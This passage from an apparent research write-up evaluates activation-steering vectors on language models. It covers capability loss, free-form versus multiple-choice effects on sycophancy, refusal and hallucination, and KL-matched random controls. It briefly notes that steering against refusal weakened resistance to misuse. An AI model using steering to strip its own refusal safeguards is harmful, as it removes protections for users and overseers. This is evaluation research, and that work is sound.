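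Both losses tended to grow with the length of the added vector relative to the model's ordinary activations, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for next-token loss and 0.57 for GSM8K. Measuring perplexity might therefore help rule out the strongest settings, but, as with edited models, a modest average rise is a poor guide to performance on any particular task.

Format is a likely reason for the gap between GSM8K and the protected benchmarks, as with the edited models that could pick a letter but not write. The three protected benchmarks only test the model's choice among given options, while GSM8K requires a worked solution. Protecting that ability would require including a test with written answers and far more than 64 questions.

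The same goes for safety. A limit on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag would not have ruled out the loss of resistance to misuse in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*

### Multiple-choice effects and free-form answers

Raj selected every setting by its effect on two-option questions. Raj also tested three of the behaviors in free-form answers, again under the 3-point limit, using 24 prompts per behavior for each model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behavior. Its input did not identify the model or setting that had produced the answer.

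| Behavior | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering toward refusal didn't increase it, and steering against hallucination slightly increased it. The table also leaves out some of the damage, because Raj removed the prompts that Llama 3.1 never finished answering, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. These were 7 of 24 prompts when steering against refusal and 5 of 24 when steering toward hallucination.

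Nobody checked the grades against human ratings, so the smaller differences may come from the judge. But better-validated evidence supports the same conclusion. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied published CAA vectors to two Llama 2 models and used three judge models, whose scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores on 180 answers. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions but none on free-form answers, while the sycophancy vector clearly increased sycophancy in free-form answers but not on multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice test can therefore lead researchers to discard a useful vector or keep a useless one.

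*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion about multiple-choice results. It compared ways of computing a steering vector and found that the average difference worked best for most behaviors in both formats. The two conclusions are compatible, because one method can be the best in both formats even if a particular vector works in only one.

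### Random directions with the same KL divergence

A steering vector can appear to work only because it damages the model. Suppose a model picks the sycophantic answer to two-option questions 20 percent of the time, and steering damages it so badly that it guesses at random. It will then pick the sycophantic answer 50 percent of the time, a rise of 30 percentage points, even though steering has not made it more sycophantic.

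Researchers usually test for this with random vectors of the same length. As the GPT-2 experiments showed, that is a weak comparison, because the model ignores many directions. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match the KL divergence on unrelated prompts instead. For a small step of size c along a direction v of length one, the earlier approximation becomes

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

with the same sensitivity matrix F. If vᵀFv is 4 for the steering vector and 0.04 for a random one, equal steps give KL values that differ by a factor of 100. The random step has to be ten times as long to disturb the model equally. Once KL is fixed at κ, the change in a behavior score s is approximately

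Δs ≈ √(2κ) (v·g) / √(vᵀFv)

where g is the direction in which s rises fastest. Two directions with the same κ disturb unrelated predictions equally, so any difference in their effects comes from how well each lines up with the behavior.

For each of the 109 settings, Raj made 20 random directions as controls and matched their KL to the real vector's on 48 prompts about the other six behaviors. The last column below shows the number of settings at which the real vector beat at least 19 of the 20 controls. The real vectors' average gain was 12.4 points.

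| Control | Average gain | Settings where the real vector won |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, same length | 0.1 points | 105 of 109 |
| Vector from shuffled answer labels | 0.1 points | 79 of 109 |
| Random direction, same KL on unrelated prompts | 0.3 points | 92 of 109 |

General damage therefore explains almost none of the average effect. The weaker result against shuffled labels is probably not a reason for doubt, because shuffled-label vectors can resemble the real vector. Raj made them by swapping the two answers in a random half or so of the training pairs before averaging. Luo and colleagues found that vectors made this way are often still similar to the real one. In Qwen3-14B, a quarter of them had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it. Others point roughly the opposite way, so the average effect is near zero even though the best of 20 can be nearly as strong as the real vector.

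General disturbance to the model sometimes accounts for part of the measured effect. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy and found that random directions with the same KL produced on average 26.5 percent of the real vector's effect. None of the 320 random directions matched the real vector, so it had an effect of its own, but without this control readers would have attributed the whole change to it.

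A vector can pass this control and still have a different effect from the one it is named for. A model steered against sycophancy should correct a user who is wrong and agree with one who is right. Luo and colleagues tested this on 64 facts, using two models and two ways of scoring the answers. When the user was wrong, the score for the correct answer rose in all four combinations of model and scoring method. When the user was right, it fell in three of them. In those three, the vector may have made the model contradict users whether or not they were right.

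The match also holds only for the prompts and tokens on which researchers compute KL. Raj compared predictions for a single next token, and Luo and colleagues compared them for 16 tokens. Two directions with equal KL on those tokens could still differ in how much they disturb a long calculation.

Raj used the random directions to test the effect on behavior, but the same control could also test the capability loss. If random directions with equal KL also lowered GSM8K scores by 10 points, the loss would come from disturbing the model that much in any direction, and the remedy would be to steer less strongly. If they lowered scores by only 2 points, something specific to the steering vector would be interfering with arithmetic, and a vector constructed differently might avoid most of the loss.
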